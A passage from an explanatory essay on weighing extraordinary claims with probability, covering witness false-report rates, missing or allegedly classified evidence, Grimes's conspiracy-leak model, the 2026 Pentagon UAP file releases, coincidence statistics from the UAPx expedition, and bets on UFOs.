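| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1,900 | 9,800 |
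| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 190,000 | 990,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 19 million | 99 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 19 billion | 99 billion |

The newspaper in the lottery example exactly meets the requirement for 99 per cent at one in 10,000, with a single printed line.

People with different background knowledge will start in different rows. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1*, a blog post that defends the maxim in this way, uses the example of a healing that believers credit to the Virgin Mary, which is much less extraordinary to a Catholic than to an atheist. The post recommends that each side list the background beliefs behind its prior. This won't settle the argument, but it will show both sides which beliefs they disagree about.

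The chance that a witness reports a true event can't exceed 100 per cent, so each figure in the table also sets a limit on the false-report rate. For testimony to make a one-in-a-million claim as likely as not, a false report of it must be rarer than one in a million. Earman uses a prior of one in 100 million to reconstruct Hume's case against religious miracles. Believers sometimes fool themselves or others, so the chance that one of them would report a miracle that didn't happen is surely far greater than one in 100 million, and the testimony can't make the miracle as likely as not.

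Earman adds that nothing in probability theory proves this. Hume was entitled to his opinion of religious witnesses, but someone else might, without contradiction, assign a much lower error rate to a particular group of careful witnesses. The two would then have to argue from evidence about those witnesses.

### Is strong evidence common?

Mark Xu argues in an online essay that we meet likelihood ratios in the millions every day. When he tells people his name, they believe him, and would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says the same. Perhaps one person in a million is called Mark Xu, so his statement must have had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. He concludes that extraordinary evidence "might be more common than you think".

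His arithmetic is right, but an introduction works like the newspaper's report. If one person in 10,000 gives a false name, chosen at random from a million equally likely names, then someone who isn't Mark Xu has a one in 10 billion chance of claiming to be him. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10 billion, and the final odds are 10,000 to 1.

One reply to Xu's essay imagines him giving his name as Lee Kuan Yew instead, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Even if that name is as rare as his own, people who give false names are much more likely to think of it. If one false name in 100 is Lee Kuan Yew, the false-report rate is one in a million, and the odds that he is telling the truth are only about even. The reply borrows the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between unlikely claims and "fishy" ones, which people would often make even if they weren't true.

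Xu is therefore right that, in ordinary life, testimony can overcome odds of a million to one. But his examples are a poor guide to claims about monsters, miracles and hidden spacecraft, which are fishy in this sense. In the same discussion, Ronny Fernandez suggests that truly extraordinary claims usually have priors well below one in a million.

### Why one witness can only do so much

A witness's likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the false-report rate. If a false report of this kind happens one time in 100, the ratio is at most 100, even for a witness who never misses a real event. A claim with a prior probability of one in a million then rises to one in 10,000 at most. Likewise, Millican's genetic test has an error rate of one in 1,000, so it can change the odds by a factor of only about 1,000.

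The false-report rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways a false report could come about. Suppose your neighbour says she has seen a dodo in the garden. If no dodo was there, there might be a 1 in 10,000 chance that she would make up the sighting, a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody would trick her with a costume or a model, and a 1 in 200 chance that she would mistake a goose for a dodo in the dark.

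| What we can rule out | False-report rate | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61% | 164 |
| Lying | 0.60% | 167 |
| Lying and trickery | 0.50% | 200 |
| An honest mistake | 0.11% | 909 |

The largest source of error limits how much her testimony can raise the probability, and here that source is an honest mistake. Ruling out a lie, like putting her under oath, barely changes the probability, but learning that she had a good torch might change it a lot.

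Marcello Herreshoff, in the discussion of Xu's essay, describes a similar limit for documents. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, looking at licences can't make you more than 99.9 per cent sure who somebody is. To be surer than that, you need evidence that the forger can't also supply.

More witnesses can raise the limit if their errors are independent, as Babbage and Earman argued. But Earman admits that he wouldn't believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people said they had experienced one. He doubts that the witnesses are independent, given all the television programmes on the subject, and that they are more likely to report an abduction if it happened than if it didn't. He doesn't set the prior at zero, because many stars have planets and he thinks it rash to rule out visitors. He says that pieces of a flying saucer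 would sway him.

One good witness can also get past the limit by reporting a detail that a mistaken person would be very unlikely to guess. Suppose the neighbour says that the bird wore a leg ring numbered 482,913, and a zoo's private register lists a dodo under that number. Someone who had misjudged a goose would guess that number about one time in a million. The testimony is now much more like the newspaper's report, and the largest remaining source of error is that she may have seen the register. An investigator who wants strong testimony should therefore ask for details that are hard to guess but possible to check.

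### Ranges

Price's reply to Hume is an early example of giving a probability as a range instead of a single figure. He took from Bayes's essay the result that if an event has happened ten times without fail, and we know nothing else about it, there is about an even chance that the odds of its happening next time are between 2 to 1 and 16 to 1.

For the dodo, a careful person might put the prior somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a million, and the likelihood ratio for the neighbour's testimony somewhere between 100 and 10,000. Combining the lowest figures gives a probability of one in a million, and combining the highest gives about one in 100. Giving only the middle of this range, one in 10,000, would make the estimate look much better founded than it is.

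Even the highest figure in the range is far below a half, so it would be wrong to believe in the dodo, and we can see that without settling the exact prior. If two people arrive at one in 100 and one in a million, they can compare their inputs to find out whether they disagree about dodos or about the neighbour. If they disagree about dodos, more information about the neighbour won't help much.

When a witness's reliability is uncertain, the chance of a false report is the average of her possible false-report rates. Suppose you think the neighbour's rate is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000. The average is 0.505 per cent, so her likelihood ratio is at most about 198. People tend to average the ratios for the two rates instead, 100 and 10,000, which gives about 5,000 and greatly overstates the strength of her testimony. If there is a fair chance that a witness is careless, the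 possibility that she is extremely reliable adds very little.

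## Weigh evidence that is missing or said to be secret

A dodo that spent the night in a hen run would probably leave droppings, a feather or a picture on the camera over the gate. If the neighbour looks in the morning and finds none of these, her story is less likely to be true than it was the night before. Missing evidence seldom proves much, but it does count, despite the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

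### The rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the claim, if true, would have produced public evidence by now, and suppose that a false claim would have produced none. The probability of finding no public evidence is then $1-p$ if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore $1-p$, so finding no evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by $1-p$.

| What the camera covers | $p$ | Odds multiplied by | A claim at 50% falls to | A claim at 1% falls to |
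|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corner of the run | 0.1 | 0.9 | 47% | 0.9% |
| Half of it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.5% |
| Nearly all of it | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05% |

The slogan is nearly right in the top row and badly wrong in the bottom one.

$p$ is high only if the thing leaves a trace, somebody looks in the right place, and the result becomes public. Few people had searched the remote valleys where the takahe survived, so decades without a sighting were weak evidence of extinction. Loch Ness is a single lake that people have searched with sonar and DNA tests, so finding no monster there is much stronger evidence against one.

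False claims can also come with false evidence. If a hoaxer would have planted a feather with probability $q$, the ratio becomes $(1-p)/(1-q)$, so the missing feather counts slightly less against the claim.

### What it costs to say "it is classified"

Secrecy lowers $p$, so people who believe in a hidden programme can reasonably explain the missing evidence by saying it is classified. But this explanation narrows their original claim. "The programme exists and is almost perfectly hidden" can't be more probable than "the programme exists", and is usually a good deal less probable.

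Suppose the prior probability of some secret programme is 1 in 1,000. If it exists, there is a 20 per cent chance that its owners hide it almost perfectly, so that public evidence would have emerged by now only 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise they hide it in the ordinary way, and evidence would have emerged 95 per cent of the time. In a million such cases:

| | Exists, ordinary secrecy | Exists, almost perfect secrecy | Doesn't exist |
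|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone looks | 800 | 200 | 999,000 |
| Still no public evidence | 40 | 190 | 999,000 |

The programme exists in 230 of the 999,230 silent cases, or about 1 in 4,300. A doubter who ignored the possibility of almost perfect secrecy would have estimated 1 in 20,000, which is too low. A believer who assumed such secrecy would have estimated 1 in 1,050, which is too high because only 200 of the 1,000 programmes are that secret.

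Of the 230 programmes that remain, 190 are almost perfectly hidden, so the believer is right that this one, if it exists, is probably hidden very well.

The answer depends heavily on the 20 per cent figure. At 90 per cent, the answer would be about 1 in 1,200, and the silence would hardly matter. But the figure must be based on something other than the silence itself, such as the record of similar secrets. Someone who raises it each time a search finds nothing is adjusting the estimate to protect the conclusion.

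For Grusch's claim to be true, secrecy must have kept every fragment, photograph and inventory from getting out for decades, even though several insiders have talked. That is possible, since guards can search bags more easily than they can stop people from talking. But Klein and Snowden both got documents out, so requiring this combination narrows the claim further.

### How long large secrets keep

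The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, began work in 1961, but the government did not disclose its existence until 1992. Thousands of people worked for it or its contractors in those 31 years, so believers in hidden programmes can fairly cite it. However, a Senate report had accidentally revealed its name in 1973, and outsiders had long known that the United States had spy satellites. The government stayed officially silent for 31 years, but that is easier than keeping a secret that nobody outside suspects.

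Doubters tend to answer that somebody always talks, which philosophers call "the argument from loose lips" (*Can you keep a secret* (2024) examines it). Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on it. He assumed that the people in on a secret mostly want to keep it, that a leak from any one of them is enough to expose it, and that leaks are rare and independent. If $N$ people know the secret, and each has a probability $r$ of leaking it in a given year, the probability that it is out after $t$ years is

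$$L=1-e^{-t\,[1-(1-r)^N]}$$

(Grimes writes $p$ for $r$.) To estimate $r$, he took three exposed scandals and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. He used high totals for the number of people who knew, such as the whole staff of the NSA, which makes each person seem less likely to leak. The last column applies each rate to a secret that 1,000 people keep for 50 years.

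| Scandal | People | Years to exposure | Leaks per person per year | 1,000 people, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 18% exposed |
| Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 19% exposed |
| Faulty FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | over 99.9% exposed |

Grimes concluded that secrets which need 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. But at his own lowest rate, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for 170 years. At the FBI rate, they would have an even chance of keeping it for only about three. Because the model's inputs allow both results, we can't use it to determine $p$ for a hidden programme, particularly when nobody outside knows how many people would share the secret.

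The paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes had applied the formula above to shrinking groups, but it is valid only if $N$ stays the same. One of his curves, for 5,000 people whose number halves every ten years, showed the chance of exposure reaching 12 per cent after 14 years and then falling, which is impossible because a secret can't become unexposed. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year, and the new curve climbs towards 30 per cent without dropping. He said his conclusions stood, because they had assumed a constant number of people.

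Another flaw is still there in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, where Grimes used the model again. The term in square brackets is the probability of at least one leak in a year, but the formula uses it as the expected number of leaks, so that number can never be more than one. A secret known to everybody on Earth would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. (For small groups the difference is negligible.)

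Critics have objected more to Grimes's data. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares him to someone who thinks all toupees look bad because he has never noticed a good one. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and those still kept would have lower leak rates. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the input values unsupportable. The Tuskegee figure is especially doubtful because doctors published results from the study in medical journals while it was going on.

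The most important assumption in Grimes's model here is that one leak is enough to expose a secret. The model does not distinguish between people talking and the release of evidence that others can check. If Grusch's informants told him the truth, the programme has already leaked, and hardly anybody outside can tell. Klein had also talked publicly for seven years before Snowden's documents settled the larger question. So people may be quite likely to talk about a large secret, while checkable evidence stays hidden for much longer.

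### The PURSUE releases, a test in progress

On 19 February 2026 President Trump announced he would direct agencies to release their files on UFOs and extraterrestrial life. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began publishing them on 8 May under the name PURSUE, the Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters. Eight batches have followed.

| Date in 2026 | Contents |
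|---|---|
| 8 May | 162 files, including State Department cables, FBI interviews and transcripts from crewed space flights |
| 22 May | Audio recordings, and more than 40 videos that members of Congress had asked for |
| 12 June | 72 files from the CIA, the FBI, NASA and the Pentagon |
| 10 July | 40 files, nearly half of them videos |
| 7 August | 41 files, including a phone recording of an aircraft's infrared display over the Gulf of Oman |
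| 18 September | 71 files, including papers from a military programme that studied aerospace threats |
| 23 October | 28 documents, including a 2008 plan for a UAP database and a 2010 report on Skinwalker Ranch in Utah |
| 20 November | 43 files, including a 1952 CIA report, an analysis of a 2023 radar event and a contractor's plans for a vault |

Anderson has followed the Pentagon's UAP file releases for the astronomy site EarthSky and finds no "smoking gun" for alien craft in any of them (*Pentagon UAP files part 8*, 2026).

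How much this counts depends on what each side should have expected the files to contain. If there are no recovered craft, the files should contain puzzling sightings, old paperwork and nothing decisive. If there are craft and the review reaches the records about them, inventories, photographs or laboratory reports should eventually appear. But if the craft's keepers have withheld those records from the president's reviewers, the files should look the same as if there were no craft.

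The releases would look different only if the review reached the records. Suppose that, given a real programme, there is a 30 per cent chance that the review reaches it, and a 50 per cent chance that the records would then have come out within eight batches. That makes $p$ 0.15, and the releases so far multiply the odds by 0.85. The 50 per cent could be lower, because agencies have tens of millions of records to review, many of them only on paper, according to the Department of War's *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)* (2026). On the other hand, an official who meant to obey the order probably wouldn't need to read them all to find a hangar.

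Tim Burchett, a Republican member of Congress, predicted that the first release would be big but a drop in the bucket compared with what was coming. The larger releases haven't happened yet. In March, Anna Paulina Luna, another Republican, demanded 46 videos that whistleblowers had identified (Binkley and Kim, 2026, *Pentagon begins releasing new files on UFOs*), and the May batch included more than 40 videos that lawmakers had requested. This is some evidence that the whistleblowers knew what the Pentagon had on file, but much weaker evidence that they were right about what the videos show.

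#### Why unresolved files settle so little

The Department of War describes the collection as "unresolved cases" and reports resolved ones separately. Cases are removed once someone identifies the object, so the collection will look much the same whether or not any of the objects are extraordinary craft. If 1,000 reports were all of ordinary things, and 40 per cent had too little data for anyone to identify them, 400 would stay unresolved. If ten of the 1,000 were really extraordinary craft, and all ten stayed unresolved, the total would be 406. Nobody could tell which was the case by watching a few hundred blurred videos.

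A recovered craft would not belong in the collection either, because its keepers would have resolved that case long ago. The keepers' papers could qualify only as historical documents, which the directive also covers.

The locations of sightings also do little to show whether alien visitors are involved. ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026) notes that recent sightings cluster in places such as Iraq, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, and attributes this to the advanced sensors that American forces have there. Visitors interested in armies would produce the same pattern. One of the most striking pictures in the first batch of files, a bronze ellipsoid appearing out of a bright light, is an FBI composite that draws on eyewitness reports, so it is still testimony.

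The releases do give outsiders a sample of what "classified" UAP files contain. One from November 1948 carries a Top Secret stamp, according to OPB's *UFO files spanning decades are released by Defense Department* (2026). Much of this material was secret and turned out to be inconclusive, so a secrecy marking is poor evidence that a file holds something extraordinary. (Officials chose which files to release, of course, and may have kept back the better ones.)

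The Pentagon has also made a statement that someone could prove false. Its website, as quoted in David's *Seventh Release of files on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena (UAP)* (2026), says that it has redacted names, locations and sensitive military details, but nothing about the "nature or existence" of any encounter. Several documents in the first batch have whole pages blacked out. If an unredacted copy of one of those pages describes a craft, the statement is false. The statement doesn't cover files that haven't been released.

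### Claims that nothing can count against

Burchett told reporters that transparency "won't all happen at once", and he may be right. But this reply gets weaker with each empty batch. If each batch has a 5 per cent chance of containing the proof when the claim is true, eight empty ones multiply the claim's odds by 0.95⁸, or 0.66, and fifty multiply them by 0.08. If there is also an even chance that the programme lies outside the review, the figures are 0.83 and 0.54, and they never fall below 0.5 however many batches come out. Saying that the review can't reach the programme therefore protects the claim from further losses, but only by halving its starting odds.

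Some people count every outcome as support for the claim. If the Pentagon releases a strange video, they say it is hiding craft. If it releases dull files, they say it is keeping the good ones back, and if it denies having any, they say that is what a cover-up would do. Suppose someone who thinks the claim 20 per cent likely would go up to at least 25 per cent on each of these outcomes. Since one of them is bound to happen, that person already knows the estimate will rise, but has learned nothing that would justify raising it.

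Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If a claim has a probability of 20 per cent and $p$ is 0.25, there is a 5 per cent chance that proof will raise it to 100 per cent and a 95 per cent chance that silence will lower it to 15.8. The weighted average is 20. Anyone who would count a release in the claim's favour therefore has to count the lack of one against it, at least a little.

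Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, treat conspiracy beliefs as a set of probabilities whose departure from Bayes' rules can be measured. In practice, the most useful question is which result would lower your estimate, and by roughly how much. It needs an answer before the next batch of evidence comes out, since almost anything can look expected afterwards.

Explaining away bad results can be rational. The philosopher Dentith argues that the way conspiracy theorists use evidence gives no general reason to doubt their theories. Scientists also explain away results that conflict with their theories. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Someone who says that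 a contractor holds the records, so the government's reviewers won't find them, could be offering the same kind of explanation if they name the contractor and somebody can check.

Doubters can fail the same test. A doubter might say that a clear video would be fake, a document would be disinformation, a whistleblower would be deluded and a president's announcement would be politics. Each objection could be fair in a particular case, but a doubter who has one for every possible piece of evidence has in effect set the prior at zero. Earman avoided this by naming pieces of a flying saucer as evidence he would accept.

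A less obvious mistake is to say that unresolved files can never show that craft exist, and then count eight batches of them as strong evidence that craft don't exist. If the files would look nearly the same whether or not craft exist, $p$ is small, and a doubter's confidence should have barely changed since 8 May.

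## Decide what to believe, what to say and whether to investigate

Believing a claim, repeating it and checking it are separate decisions, and they need different amounts of evidence because a mistake does a different amount of harm in each case. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the neighbour's dodo is real. That is far too low to believe her or for the local paper to announce that dodos are back, but it may still be worth taking two minutes to check the camera over the gate.

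If acting on a claim gains $G$ when the claim is true and loses $L$ when it is false, acting pays on average when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{L}{G}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the claim is true. If a false dodo story would do the newspaper nine times as much harm as a true one would do it good, the editor needs odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Somebody who checks the camera loses only two minutes if there is no dodo, so a tiny probability is enough. Belief needs a high probability, because people who believe something tend to stop checking it and build other conclusions on it.

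Repeating a claim can do harm even when the words are accurate. "My neighbour says she saw a dodo" is true whether or not there is a dodo, but listeners will count it as evidence, and the next person to tell the story may leave out the neighbour. Adding that she saw a grey shape at two in the morning takes only a few more words and lets listeners judge for themselves.

### Accepting a claim and pursuing it

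In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, explains that this distinction shows how new theories can catch up with established ones. A new theory has almost always had fewer tests, so it could never catch up if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory. When Copernicus began to promote a sun-centred system, nobody had worked one out in full. On one reading, he judged that the earth-centred systems were unlikely to become both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better with a fresh start.

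Pursuing an idea doesn't require even a weak belief in it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that scientists study simplified models that they know to be false. They also draw on the American philosopher Charles Peirce's idea of an economy of research. There are far more hypotheses than anyone can test, so scientists should weigh what they expect to learn from a test against the resources it would take. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, develops this idea into a family of decision-theoretic models.

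A claim with only a 1 per cent chance of being true can be worth investigating. For example, a retired porter tells a museum director that a crate in the store holds a stuffed dodo, and the director thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is right. A genuine stuffed dodo would be worth $1 million to the museum. A search costs $2,000 and has an even chance of finding the dodo if it is there, since many of the crates are mislabelled. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $5,000, which is more than the search costs.

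If it fails, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent, and the director can do the sum again. (Assume that each new search has the same even chance of success.)

| Search | Probability beforehand | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Second | 0.5% | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Third | 0.25% | $1,300 | $2,000 |

The director should search twice and then stop, without ever having believed the porter. The break-even probability is 0.4 per cent.

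Mistaken finds can change whether a search is worthwhile. If one search in 100 would lead the museum to mistake a model covered in goose feathers for the real thing, and each mistake would cost it $400,000, the expected loss from mistakes is nearly $4,000 per search. That makes even the first search a bad idea, unless the museum can arrange a better test for feathers.

The economist Robin Hanson applies similar reasoning to UFOs in *UFO As Aliens Odds, Spending*, on Overcoming Bias. The median respondent to his polls put the chance that UFOs are aliens at about 1.3 in 100,000. Hanson reckons that spending in proportion to this would come to about $15 million a year, slightly below what the world seems to spend now. His own estimate is above 1 per cent, which by the same rule would justify more than $12 billion a year. But the right budget also depends on how much we would learn from additional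 spending, and nobody has described a $12 billion search that would probably settle the matter. And a search that keeps failing should get less money.

A poor record of results can also be a reason to stop investigating. The University of Colorado's study for the Air Force concluded in 1969 that 21 years of studying UFOs had added nothing to scientific knowledge. Vidal and colleagues note that several scientists accused the study of deciding its conclusion in advance. Even if the conclusion was fair, it was mostly a judgment about whether the research had been worthwhile, and it doesn't show that every sighting had an ordinary cause.

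An inquiry is more worthwhile if it would teach people something whatever the answer. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists expected to be informative whether or not it found the Higgs boson. A similar rule for searches for alien technology is that every search should produce interesting results even if there are no aliens. A camera network that watches for strange craft could also record meteors, birds and drones near airports, which makes it much easier to justify than a search for craft alone.

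### Suspending judgment is different from saying 50 per cent

Suspending judgment means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. It differs from giving the claim a probability of 50 per cent, which is a definite opinion that should make someone willing to bet on either side at even money.

People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Suppose a light in the sky might have been a satellite, a drone or an alien craft. If you gave each explanation 50 per cent, the total would be 150 per cent. Giving each a third would fix the total, but it would make an alien craft as likely as a satellite merely because you listed three explanations.

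It makes sense to suspend judgment when reasonable estimates of a claim's probability fall on both sides of the figure that matters for the decision, even if all the estimates are low. The sensible estimates for the neighbour's dodo ran from one in a million to one in 100. All of these are too low for belief, so there is no reason to suspend judgment about whether to believe her. But the museum's break-even figure of 0.4 per cent falls inside the range, so if checking her story cost as much as searching the store, it would be reasonable to be undecided about whether to check it.

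The Havana cases are a good candidate for suspending judgment about the cause, because American agencies disagreed about whether a foreign state was responsible and outsiders can't see the intelligence. A person can still be sure that the patients need treatment, whether or not a foreign state was responsible.

Suspending judgment can also become a way to avoid an obvious answer. If we stay undecided about whether a dodo visited the hen run because nobody has disproved it, we would have to stay undecided about whether a unicorn did too.

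### What to ask for next

Fischer, in *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, argues that the experiments most worth doing have a clear signal, good precision and a simple design. A clear, precise result teaches more, and a simple design costs less. By the same standard, these are the best things to ask for when all you have is testimony, starting with the one that usually gives the most for the least effort:

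1. The original recording, with its time, place and sensor details. Somebody already has it, and a copy is cheap. In July 2021 a team called UAPx, which included physicists from the University at Albany, spent a week watching the sky around Catalina Island in California, and people there filmed a bright oval through night-vision goggles. Szydagis, Knuth and colleagues (2023), in *Initial Results From the First Field Expedition of UAPx*, describe how the time and place matched a pass of the International Space Station. The phone's pixel size and focal length gave the object's angular width, and at the station's distance that meant about 110 metres. The station is 108 metres long.
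2. A record from a second, independent sensor. On two occasions, one of UAPx's infrared cameras showed dozens of objects raining into the sea. Another camera pointing the same way recorded nothing to match, and two outside experts separately identified a common camera fault. A second camera placed far enough away can also measure distance, by comparing the two directions.
3. Documents with a checkable origin. A useful document has an author, an office, a date and a reference number, so that an investigator can look for the matching entry in a register that the witness doesn't control.
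4. A sample with a custody record, meaning a list of everyone who has held it and when. Several laboratories could then measure its isotopes, which are versions of an element that differ in weight. The proportions can show whether the material formed outside the solar system.

A genuine sample could be far more decisive than anything else on the list. It comes last because few witnesses can offer one, and because a fragment with no recorded history still depends on testimony about where it came from. Isotopes could point to an interstellar origin, but Vidal and colleagues call such evidence a first lead, since natural rocks can also arrive from other stars. Investigators would still have to show that someone had manufactured the material.

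The same review gives an example of how missing sensor details can leave a dispute unresolved. Two astronomers argued in 2022 that a meteor seen in 2014 had come from another star, and an expedition searched the seabed off Papua New Guinea for its remains. Other researchers dispute the origin. The original measurements came from a military instrument whose uncertainties are secret, so those data will probably never settle the argument. The armed forces have good reason for this secrecy, because an enemy could use knowledge of a sensor's sensitivity. As a compromise, an outside analyst with a security clearance could see the details and publish only the resulting distance and speed, with their margins of error.

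### Three and five standard deviations

UAPx's most puzzling recording shows a dark spot with bright dots inside it. A camera at Laguna Beach filmed it at about four in the morning on 16 July 2021, and about two minutes later a small radiation detector registered an unusually energetic particle. The coincidence looked remarkable, and the team calculated how often it would happen by chance.

If two devices are triggered at random, at rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, and we count any two events within a time $\Delta t$ of each other as simultaneous, the rate of accidental matches is

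$$R=2\,r_1\,r_2\,\Delta t$$

The camera saved 1,716 clips in 396,300 seconds, or 0.00433 a second. Particles of that energy arrived at a rate of 1.65 per million seconds, about one a week. The team allowed 60 seconds for differences between the clocks. Both devices were running together for 194,895 seconds, so the expected number of accidental matches is

$$2\times 0.00433\times 0.00000165\times 60\times 194{,}895\approx 0.17$$

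which the team rounds to 0.2. There was therefore a chance of nearly 20 per cent that such a match would turn up at least once. A careless calculation, which divides 0.2 by the number of clips, gives about 0.01 per cent. It answers the wrong question, because the team would have been just as excited by a match with any of the 1,716. The clocks actually put the two events 127 seconds apart, and a window that wide raises the chance to about 30 per cent.

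Szydagis and colleagues then propose that the whole field treat a coincidence between two or more detectors as an ambiguity, worth further study, if it reaches 3 standard deviations. They would have researchers declare a genuine anomaly only at 5 standard deviations, the customary threshold in particle physics. Chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme about once in 740 tries at 3 standard deviations and once in 3.5 million at 5.

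The thresholds are a big improvement on "it looked strange", but one limit is that analysts can choose what to count. The team found another energetic particle a few minutes earlier, close to a different clip. Multiplying the probabilities for the whole sequence gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent, which passes the 3-standard-deviation mark. The researchers warn that this multiplication may be unjustified, and they don't classify anything they recorded as a true anomaly. The safest remedy is to decide what will count as a coincidence before collecting the data.

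The rule's other limit is that it tests only for chance. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light at 6 standard deviations, and the main cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. A result at five standard deviations can make chance a very poor explanation and still leave faulty equipment, or a fly on the lens, as likely as before. The likelihood ratio for a strange cause has to count against those explanations too.

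### How to word a conclusion

A careful sentence keeps apart what somebody observed, what somebody concluded from it, and how probable the conclusion is. The UAPx recording can serve as a test:

| Version | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Physicists have detected radiation from a UFO off California." | It treats the spot as an object and the particle as coming from it. Nobody established either. |
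| "The physicists' UFO was a fly on the camera." | The team blew a scrap of black paper off the camera dome to imitate a fly. That reproduced some features of the recording, but not all. |
| "A camera filmed a dark spot, and a detector registered an energetic particle about two minutes later. The team has not identified the spot, and such a match had nearly a 20 per cent chance of happening by accident." | Nothing, though it is longer. |

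The 20 per cent in the last version is the chance of the coincidence if the two events were unrelated. It does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance that something strange happened.

A probability should also be tied to a precise claim. On Econlib (2021), the economist Scott Sumner put the chance that intelligent life is visiting Earth at 1 in 100, and the chance that the UFOs people see are its spacecraft at 1 in 1,000. Quoting either figure as "the odds of aliens" would misreport him.

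It is better to give the probability of an extraordinary claim as a number or range, and to say where it came from, because probability words are less exact than they seem. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 per cent, which is higher than many readers would guess. Its lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 per cent, so the scale has no word for one in 10,000. Writing "we cannot rule it out" doesn't inform the reader, because that is true of nearly every claim.

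### What a bet can show

A bet gives people a financial reason to state their probabilities accurately. In June 2023, RatsWrongAboutUAP, a user of the online forum LessWrong, offered to bet that the forum's members were too confident that UFOs have ordinary causes. The user would pay them immediately, and they would pay back a much larger sum if they lost. The user would win if, within five years, forum members came to think it more likely than not that some UFO cases had a cause beyond our current picture of the world, such as alien visitors, even if they disagreed about which cause.

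RatsWrongAboutUAP soon paid $4,864 to nine people and then asked for odds of at least 150 to 1. Several early bettors had agreed to 50 to 1, according to *Yet More UFO Betting*, a later thread on the forum. One of them received about $2,000 and would owe $100,000 if they lost the bet, which has a deadline of 14 June 2028. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put up $150,000 against $1,000, but excluded sightings after 19 July 2023 in case secret AI projects produced strange craft. These bets are still open.

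Other people have settled on very different terms:

| Bettors | Stakes | Time limit | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RatsWrongAboutUAP and Yudkowsky | $1,000 now against $150,000 later | Five years | Forum members think an extraordinary cause more likely than not |
| Two forum members, about a year later | $1,000 now against $50,000 later | Five years | The doubter's own probability passes 40 per cent, or 10 per cent if there is an overwhelming consensus |
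| The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan | $10 now against $10,000 later, rising 5 per cent a year | Until one of them dies | Caplan becomes convinced |
| The sceptic Michael Shermer and the astronomer Avi Loeb | $1,000, for Loeb's own research project whoever wins | End of 2030 | Two of three American scientific bodies confirm a discovery |

The second bet comes from a LessWrong thread called *Another UFO Bet*, the third from Econlib and the fourth from Skeptic, Shermer's magazine.

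Yudkowsky breaks even if his chance of having to pay is 1 in 150, or 0.67 per cent, so his bet suggests he thought the chance was lower, though not by how much. One person who offered 50 to 1 said the true odds were more like 1,000 to 1, but that nobody should bet more than they could bear to lose.

A refusal to bet shows even less. *Yet More UFO Betting* offered $1,000 at 75 to 1 to anyone who would lock up $75,000 with a third party for three years. At 5 per cent interest, that money would earn nearly $12,000 elsewhere, so even a person certain of winning should decline. Losing $150,000 could also ruin someone who would hardly notice an extra $1,000. To get round this, one commenter suggested that each side stake $1,000 and a random draw decide whether the loser pays. The believer would collect after 99.33 per cent of wins and the doubter after 0.66 per cent.

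Loopholes limit how small a probability a bet can measure. A commenter in *Another UFO Bet* declined to bet because, if the main claim is very unlikely, most ways to lose involve a flaw in the wording. Suppose you think there is a one in 100,000 chance that alien craft are real, but a one in 500 chance that a dispute over the terms would make you lose the bet. Giving odds of 1,000 to 1 would then be a bad bet, although your belief about alien craft alone would justify about 100,000 to 1.

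The settlement terms also determine what the bet is about. Hanson could be right about aliens and never collect, because Caplan has to see something that convinces him. Kalshi, a company that runs a market on whether officials will confirm alien life, says its traders are trying to predict government behaviour, not alien behaviour. A high price there might mean only that traders expect a careless announcement.

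### Credulity and ridicule

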